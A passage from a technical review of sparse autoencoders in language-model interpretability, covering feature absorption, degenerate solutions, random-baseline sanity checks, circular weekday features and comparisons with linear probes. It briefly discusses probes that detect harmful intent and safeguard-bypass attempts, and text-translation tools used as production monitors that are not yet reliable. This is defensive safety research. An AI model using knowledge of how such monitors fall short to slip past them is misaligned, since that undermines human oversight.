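Neither theorem shows how much the gap matters in practice. Vafaii's team, which includes Olshausen, built a model that has no encoder and finds each input's code iteratively. They compared it with one-pass SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens. One test measures whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leaves its other attributes alone. The new model scored 0.83, and the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.75. When a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, its accuracy was 78.9% with the new model and 77.4% with the SAE. The difference was smaller with five latents.

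These gains cannot all come from the better search, because the new model also learns its atoms differently. A second model in the comparison also searched for each input's code but updated its atoms with a standard optimiser, and it scored 0.69 on the attribute test, below the one-pass SAE. Vafaii and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who replaced an SAE's encoder with an iterative search over the same atoms and found that this did not close the gap in feature recovery, because the atoms themselves were the bottleneck.

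Rare features are part of the difficulty. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an atom is proportional to how often its feature is active, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 is learned about 100 times more slowly than one active on one token in 100. Vafaii and colleagues use a learning rule that removes this dependence on frequency under idealised conditions. Slow learning may also help explain why Gerasimov's unstable latents were the rarer ones.

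Nelson and colleagues tested whether a stronger encoder makes SAEs more reproducible. They changed a TopK SAE in three steps, first allowing negative strengths, then penalising overlap between atoms that compete, and finally using a five-pass encoder of the kind Gregor and LeCun proposed.

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
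| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + five-pass encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with random feature directions, the five-pass encoder raised the overlap of active latents from 0.49 to 0.997, as the theory suggested it might. On Pythia activations, it gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement. For real activations, this is evidence against Klindt and colleagues' suspicion that SAEs learn different features because their encoders are weak. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation.

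Allowing negative strengths helped most, reportedly because ordinary SAEs often contain two atoms pointing in nearly opposite directions, which uses two latents for one line. But the toy models also store unrelated features in opposite directions. If a language model does this, a latent that can be negative would represent both features. The runs would then agree more, but each latent would be less meaningful.

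### Strengths that come out too low

A latent can be right about which feature is present and wrong about how strongly. The L1 penalty causes this by design. Suppose one atom of length 1 matches the activation vector with a score of s, and no other atom is involved. The best strength a minimises

(s − a)² + λa,

which gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 comes out as 0.9, a strength of 0.3 as 0.2, and anything below 0.1 disappears. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak features suffer proportionally more. Shi and colleagues count this shrinkage among the sources of reconstruction error that remain even when an SAE has found the right directions.

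The older literature contains both the shrinkage bias and ways to avoid it. Olshausen and Field's rule for finding a code has a term that pulls each coefficient towards zero, and with the penalty |u| the pull is equally strong on every active coefficient. Basis pursuit avoids the bias by minimising the sum of absolute coefficients only among codes that fit the data exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which dates from the early 1990s, selects atoms and then refits their strengths without a penalty.

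JumpReLU and TopK SAEs follow the same principle. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes JumpReLU with threshold θ as ReLU(s − θ), plus θ whenever s exceeds θ. The added θ restores exactly what the ReLU term subtracts. However, dropping the L1 penalty also removes a way of selecting among codes that fit equally well, and Paulo and Belrose's comparison suggests that more accurate strengths in SAEs come with less agreement between runs.

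### How a general feature disappears

Accurate strengths don't help if the right latent fails to activate. Suppose a network represents "is written in French" in the direction (1, 0) and "is a French legal document" in the direction (0, 1). Out of 100 inputs, 60 are not in French, 30 are French but not legal, and 10 are French legal documents, which activate both features. The faithful SAE has one latent for each feature, with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1).

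A second SAE keeps the atom (1, 0) but replaces the other with (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features. Its encoder gives the French latent the row (1, −1) and the legal latent the row (0, 1.41). On a French legal document, h = (1, 1), so the French latent scores 0 and the legal latent scores 1.41. The reconstruction is 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1) again.

| Input | Number | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
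|---|---|---|---|
| Not French | 60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French, not legal | 30 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| French legal document | 10 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Total activation over 100 inputs | | 50 | 44 |
| Latents used over 100 inputs | | 50 | 40 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second is sparser by either measure, so it has a lower training loss. Its French latent fires only on French text, and its strongest examples show no errors, yet it misses a quarter of all French inputs. David Chanin and colleagues named this failure absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one. They derived it for any feature that occurs only together with a more general one. The failure in this example does not depend on superposition, since the two directions are perpendicular.

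Shi and colleagues describe a clear case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on words that begin with S, and agrees fairly well with a classifier trained to detect such words. But it does not fire on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. Removing the "short" latent on that word lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 on its internal scale, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When the researchers first took the classifier's direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had this effect, so the latent was supplying the information that the word begins with S.

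Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and rose with both width and sparsity. Those rates depend on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and they were measured on a single spelling task.

**Splitting** is a related effect, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting need not mean that the network itself makes finer distinctions. They drew artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the data had exactly two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents. This held for penalty weights up to about 7, and more data would not have changed it. In GPT-2, they found a yes-or-no property of a sentence, the position of a name, spread across at least ten latents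 that fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts.

Features that span more than one direction are also prone to splitting. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Each SAE atom is a single direction, so an SAE covers a curved shape with many atoms, each responding to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs. They also found that individual atoms match weakly across runs, but the shapes that groups of atoms cover match better, which fits Gerasimov's explanation of instability. Hindupur and colleagues add that TopK SAEs in effect assume that every concept has the same number of dimensions, since they use the same number of latents for every input.

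If an SAE is too narrow, the opposite happens. Suppose the SAE in the French example has only one latent and no learned offset. With the atom (1, 0), it misses the legal feature on 10 inputs, for a total squared error of 10. Tilting the atom to (0.96, 0.29) reduces the error to 7, because the legal feature never appears without the French one, but the latent then mixes the two features. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Minimizing reconstruction error causes it, with or without a sparsity penalty.

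Every width therefore involves a trade-off. Shi and colleagues summarise a large comparison of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, in which going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores for every design but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE. That design requires progressively larger groups of latents to each reconstruct the input alone, which protects general latents by building a hierarchy into the SAE.

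Whether merging is an error also depends on the network. In the toy models of superposition, a network with too few dimensions to store every feature separately stored only the combination of features that tend to occur together. An SAE that merged the same features would describe that network correctly, although its features would not match those in the data.

### What independence left out

Older theory had the tools to anticipate absorption but mostly excluded the case by assuming that features are independent. Olshausen and Field's penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient. If minimizing the cost is read as a search for the most probable code, as Harpur suggested, such a sum means that each coefficient is drawn independently of the rest. Independent component analysis makes the same assumption. If "French" and "legal" were independent, some legal documents would not be in French.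 Their activation vector (0, 1) is not a non-negative combination of the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so the absorbed dictionary would leave half of the vector's squared length unexplained.

Hillar and Sommer did not assume independence, but their guarantee requires samples of every combination of k features. Their argument also shows which direction may be wrong when some combinations are missing. With at most two features active, French text about cooking and French text about law give two planes that meet along the French direction, so the French atom is determined. The legal feature never appears with any feature except French, so only one plane contains it, and any direction in that plane other than the French one reproduces the data equally well. In the absorbed dictionary, the French atom is correct and the legal atom has moved. The direction of the move follows from the preference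 for sparse codes, not from the theorem.

Nelson and colleagues' recent theorem has the same limitation. It assumes that for every latent, some pair of inputs shares only that latent. The faithful code for the French example violates this assumption, because any two legal documents also share the French latent. The absorbed code can satisfy it, because the legal latent fires without the French one. The theorem could therefore guarantee reproducible codes for two SAEs that have both absorbed the same feature.

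Treating inputs as independent causes a different kind of fragmentation. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied SAEs on vision models, which produce one activation vector for each small patch of an image. The usual training loss is a sum over separate patches, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. Using one latent for a whole lawn therefore gives no lower loss than using several latents that each cover scattered pieces of it. Because neighbouring patches are strongly related, the researchers added a loss term that encourages similar codes for neighbouring patches, and a second part of the code for local details such as edges. On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery of the concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On real images, the latents covered more coherent regions, but some accuracy on fine detail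 was lost.

### Zero error without a true feature

Absorption and hedging happen because they lower the training loss. Training can also settle on a wrong solution that the loss does not favor. According to *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025), Jingyi Cui and colleagues derived necessary conditions for recovery in SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding. The paper's own analysis allows the two sets of weights to differ.

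Tang and colleagues first consider the reconstruction error alone and show that it can be zero even when the SAE has found none of the features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE has three latents with the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), used both as encoder rows and as atoms. When only the first feature is active, the first two latents fire at 0.71 each and their contributions sum to exactly (1, 0). When only the second is active, the first and third latents reconstruct (0, 1). The error is zero, but no atom has a cosine above 0.71 with either feature.

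This code uses two latents where one would do, so a strong enough sparsity penalty would rule it out, but a TopK SAE with k = 2 would allow it. That agrees with a finding by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reported by Shi and colleagues, that SAEs learn degenerate mixtures if they allow too many active latents. Allowing too few produces mixtures of correlated features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used SAEs allow too few.

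Training can also stall with a polysemantic latent even though a perfect solution exists. Suppose an SAE for the same two features has two latents. The first has the encoder row (1, 1) and the atom (0.5, 0.5), and the second is dead. Each feature alone activates the first latent at strength 1 and is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5). The errors for the two features are equal and opposite, so they cancel when gradient descent adjusts the atom. Both errors are perpendicular to the atom, so the encoder gets no gradient. The dead latent gets none either, so the SAE stays where it is.

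Tang and colleagues prove that points like this exist for every division of the features among latents, provided that an encoder can produce the division and it puts at least two features on one latent. They also show that if a general feature consists of subtypes, as "dog" consists of breeds, an encoder that can group the breeds under one latent can also split off one of them. Training can therefore stall at a solution with absorption, even without a sparsity penalty that favours it. However, the analysis treats each input as if only one feature were active, which is accurate only when each feature is active on less than 1/n of inputs.

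Bricken and colleagues had already found it useful to revive dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. According to the theory, this helps because it moves the SAE away from such a point. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, and the one with revived latents reached a lower final loss than the one without them.

They also measured recovery on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active on about 1% of inputs. This is an easy case for compressed sensing, since k ln(n/k) is only about 46, far below 768. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the features to within a cosine of 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosine with a true feature was 0.21 and 0.24, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. The ReLU result is probably due more to the training settings than to the design,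 because Sharkey and colleagues' ReLU SAE recovered nearly all of its artificial features once λ was in the right range.

To reduce the number of wrong solutions, Tang and colleagues tie some latents to known directions. On the artificial data, this raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. For an image model, they used each labelled class's average activation vector as a known direction. The method depends on having such labels, but SAEs are most useful where researchers don't yet know which features to look for.

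## Whether recovered features belong to the network

Olshausen and Field's atoms described photographs compactly, but they needed recordings from real cells to address whether the visual cortex uses those atoms. Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about language models. A researcher who labels a latent "is written in French" usually means that the model has such a variable and that its later layers use it. This is a stronger claim than that the latent's atom helps reconstruct the activations.

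An accurate label does not show that a feature belongs to the network, and a successful intervention does not always show it either. Suppose a layer's activation vector is (f₁, f₂), where f₁ is the strength of "is written in French" and f₂ the strength of "mentions a dog", and the later layers use only the sum f₁ + f₂. An SAE can find both features, people will label them correctly, and raising either latent will change the output, but the network treats the two as a single quantity. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

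Researchers have therefore run control experiments to check whether the usual quality scores fall for dictionaries or networks that have had little or no chance to learn features.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept the atoms fixed at random directions and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's weights random and trained the atoms and thresholds. The third let the atoms move during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

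One of their tests measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept. Another measures how well editing the latents changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. The editing score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE with about 160 active latents per token.

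| Version | Variance explained | Concept from one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or doing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The SAE with fixed atoms predicts concepts nearly as well as a trained SAE, probably because some of its tens of thousands of latents will track any given concept by chance. At editing, it is barely better than doing nothing. Over repeated runs with several designs, layers and models, the trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

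The version with atoms kept near their starting points is the most troubling for SAEs, because it matched the trained SAE at editing and nearly matched it on automatic interpretability scores (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, and they infer that these atoms cannot have learned the model's features.

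That inference is too strong, because an atom held to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only 0.02. So the atoms may be partly random and partly learned. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, and with that limit the editing score fell only to 0.68.

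Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The formula for basis pursuit's recovery boundary implies that recovering such codes takes about 139 dimensions, even if the decoder knows the feature directions. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE still found 99.9% of the directions. Three other SAE designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

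When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, every SAE design explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features in this data set account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

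### A precedent from image recognition

Fifteen years earlier, Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked whether sparse coding worked well in image recognition because of its learned dictionary or because of the way it computes codes. They paired several dictionaries with several encoders, computed codes for small patches of each image, and trained a linear classifier on the codes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each dictionary had 1,600 atoms and each patch had 108 values. The table gives classification accuracy with two of the encoders.

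| Source of the atoms | Sparse coding encoder | Simple threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen image patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Patches copied from the training images did almost as well as a learned dictionary. With the simple threshold, they reached 79.1% accuracy on a separate test set, compared with 78.8% when sparse coding was used for both the dictionary and the encoder. Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only need to cover the input space roughly, and that the choice of encoder matters more.

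The parallel with Korznikov's experiment is only partial, because random patches are samples of the data and so already contain its edges and textures. When Coates and Ng used the sparse coding encoder, atoms made of random numbers did worse than random patches by about 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on Caltech 101, another image collection. On a third collection, NORB, the gap was only 0.3 points. Korznikov's fixed atoms also reconstructed 0.57 of the variance when their random directions matched the spread of the activations, compared with 0.43 when they pointed anywhere.

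The two experiments also measured different things. Coates and Ng's classifier combined 12,800 numbers per image, so no single atom had to mean anything, whereas interpretability researchers label and edit latents one at a time. But the 2011 result, which Korznikov and colleagues do not cite, shows that a sparse code can be useful without a carefully learned dictionary, so usefulness alone is weak evidence that the atoms are the right ones.

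### Interpretable latents in an untrained network

A different control randomises the network but not the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

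Automatic explanations were scored for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, while scores for the random-input control stayed near chance. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

The likely reason is that text already has sparse structure. Each word appears rarely, and a transformer starts by giving each token its own vector. If a layer's input is h = Wf and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix A, the output is

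Ah = (AW)f,

which has the same sparse code with different directions. Isely, Hillar and Sommer relied on the same fact when they recovered image codes through a random compression. An SAE on a random transformer may thus be correct about the activations, but its features belong to the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with ReLUs makes its inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect dominates.

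The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Other experiments have separated trained networks from random ones more clearly. Bricken and colleagues included a random one-layer transformer in their 2023 study and could distinguish it from the trained one using automatic scores. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of small models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more of the structure of chess games from a trained network than from a random one. A useful chess concept, such as a knight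 attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare or tied to one input symbol, so a network is less likely to represent it without training.

### Days of the week

Even a well-trained dictionary would misdescribe the network if the network's own units were not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into either independent parts or parts that are never active together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude, for example, is reducible because it can be split into two independent features.

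In "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", Engels et al. used SAEs to search for multidimensional features. They grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the representation of Monday to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane from the SAE's atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels, and much better when they applied it two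 layers earlier. So the SAE had located something that Mistral uses, but the useful unit was a group of atoms.

Finding a feature in a network does not show that the network uses it. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and random guessing would get 7 on average.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a simpler origin for the circles. Suppose each month is an ordinary one-dimensional feature, and the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The strongest patterns in such data, apart from all the months rising together, are a cosine and a sine wave over the year. A network that keeps only those two patterns places month i at

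(cos(30° × i), sin(30° × i)),

which is a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Its directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and so did the raw word counts before any training.

In this arrangement, overlap helps reconstruction. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, each is evidence for the other. The arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of about length 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly n, whereas keeping only the data's main patterns requires only m. For this autoencoder, with m = 1,000, the first total is ten times the second, so weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circle. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy models tend to put correlated features side by side when they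 lack room to separate them.

Cyclic correlations don't always produce a circle, however. The ReLU autoencoder, trained on twelve artificial features with such correlations, learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs when it had six to ten. The explanation is compatible with Engels's interventions, since word statistics may create the circle and a model may then use it for calendar arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues accept that correlations can't explain every such shape, and propose a separate class of features whose directions encode a value.

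Engels and colleagues suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. These stable regions extended outwards from the centre like seven spokes.

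Clock times moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. In prompts ending "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it along a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, weekday activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

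Gupta and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the day mostly moves an activation along the spokes, towards or away from the centre, rather than between them. A one-dimensional feature of varying strength would behave this way, so an SAE with one latent per day may describe weekday activations quite well. It would still leave out the order of the days, which Mistral's arithmetic seems to depend on and which is found only in the angles between the days' directions.

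### Probes, prompts and steering

If SAEs recover variables that a network uses, those variables should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

A linear probe, a linear readout trained on labelled examples, performed almost perfectly, while the best single latent did much worse. About 20 latents together could fit the training data but generalised less well than the probe. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also generalised less well, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

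The probe had an advantage because its designers already knew what to look for. But the result still matters for the claim that latents are the network's own units. If the model had a single variable for harmful intent and the SAE had isolated it, one latent should have been enough to detect it. Either the SAE missed the variable or the model spreads harmful intent over many features.

AxBench, a benchmark from a Stanford group, compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in its activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by training the model further. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation vector for text without the concept from the average for text with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Anthropic had not compared its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with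 prompting.

The title of a 2026 reply to AxBench claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". This is compatible with AxBench's findings, since there may be better ways to choose and apply latents than the ones AxBench tried. Makelov and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on data for a particular task do better on that task than general-purpose ones. However, choosing the data brings back some of the human guidance that SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

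SAEs are harder to justify when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, because they can take far more computing power than a linear probe. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, while a linear probe needs little. Shi and colleagues judge that recovered features do support useful detection and intervention in particular settings.

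Steering results are also weaker evidence than they seem about whether a feature belongs to the network. A prompt changes the output through the whole network, so a successful prompt does not show that an atom is wrong. An atom can steer well just because it overlaps with a direction the network uses, as in the example of French and dogs.

### Changes of direction at the laboratories

By March 2025, Anthropic had largely moved from SAEs to transcoders and related methods. In December 2025, a group led by Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind argued that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made too little progress towards near-term goals, and proposed choosing methods by their results on practical safety problems.

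Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would shift towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

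This change of goals does not show that SAE latents are unreal. Written descriptions of activations also face the problem Heap and colleagues exposed, because a plausible description may reflect the text the model is reading rather than what the model does with it.

### Warnings from earlier interpretability research

One criticism is that the failures of SAE latents should not have been surprising, because mechanistic interpretability set itself apart from older work on explaining machine learning models and then ran into the same weaknesses.

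The complaint based on random networks has a precedent in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not be explaining what the classifier had learned. Heap and colleagues credit that work for the idea behind their control. Korznikov's paper has a title much like that of Adebayo's, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", but does not list that paper in its references.

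The distinction between presence and use is also older. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 that trained classifiers to read grammatical and other information from a network's activations. They say researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. They also say that later disputes over whether a transformer's attention weights explain its output resemble the arguments about saliency maps.

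In a cautionary 2017 neuroscience study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods for analysing brains to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings are fully known. The methods found interesting structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Not all of this work ignored earlier lessons. Bricken and colleagues ran the random-network control at the start, on a one-layer transformer, and their measure distinguished the trained network from the random one. The problem appeared only when Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models, two years after researchers had begun to rely on the scores.
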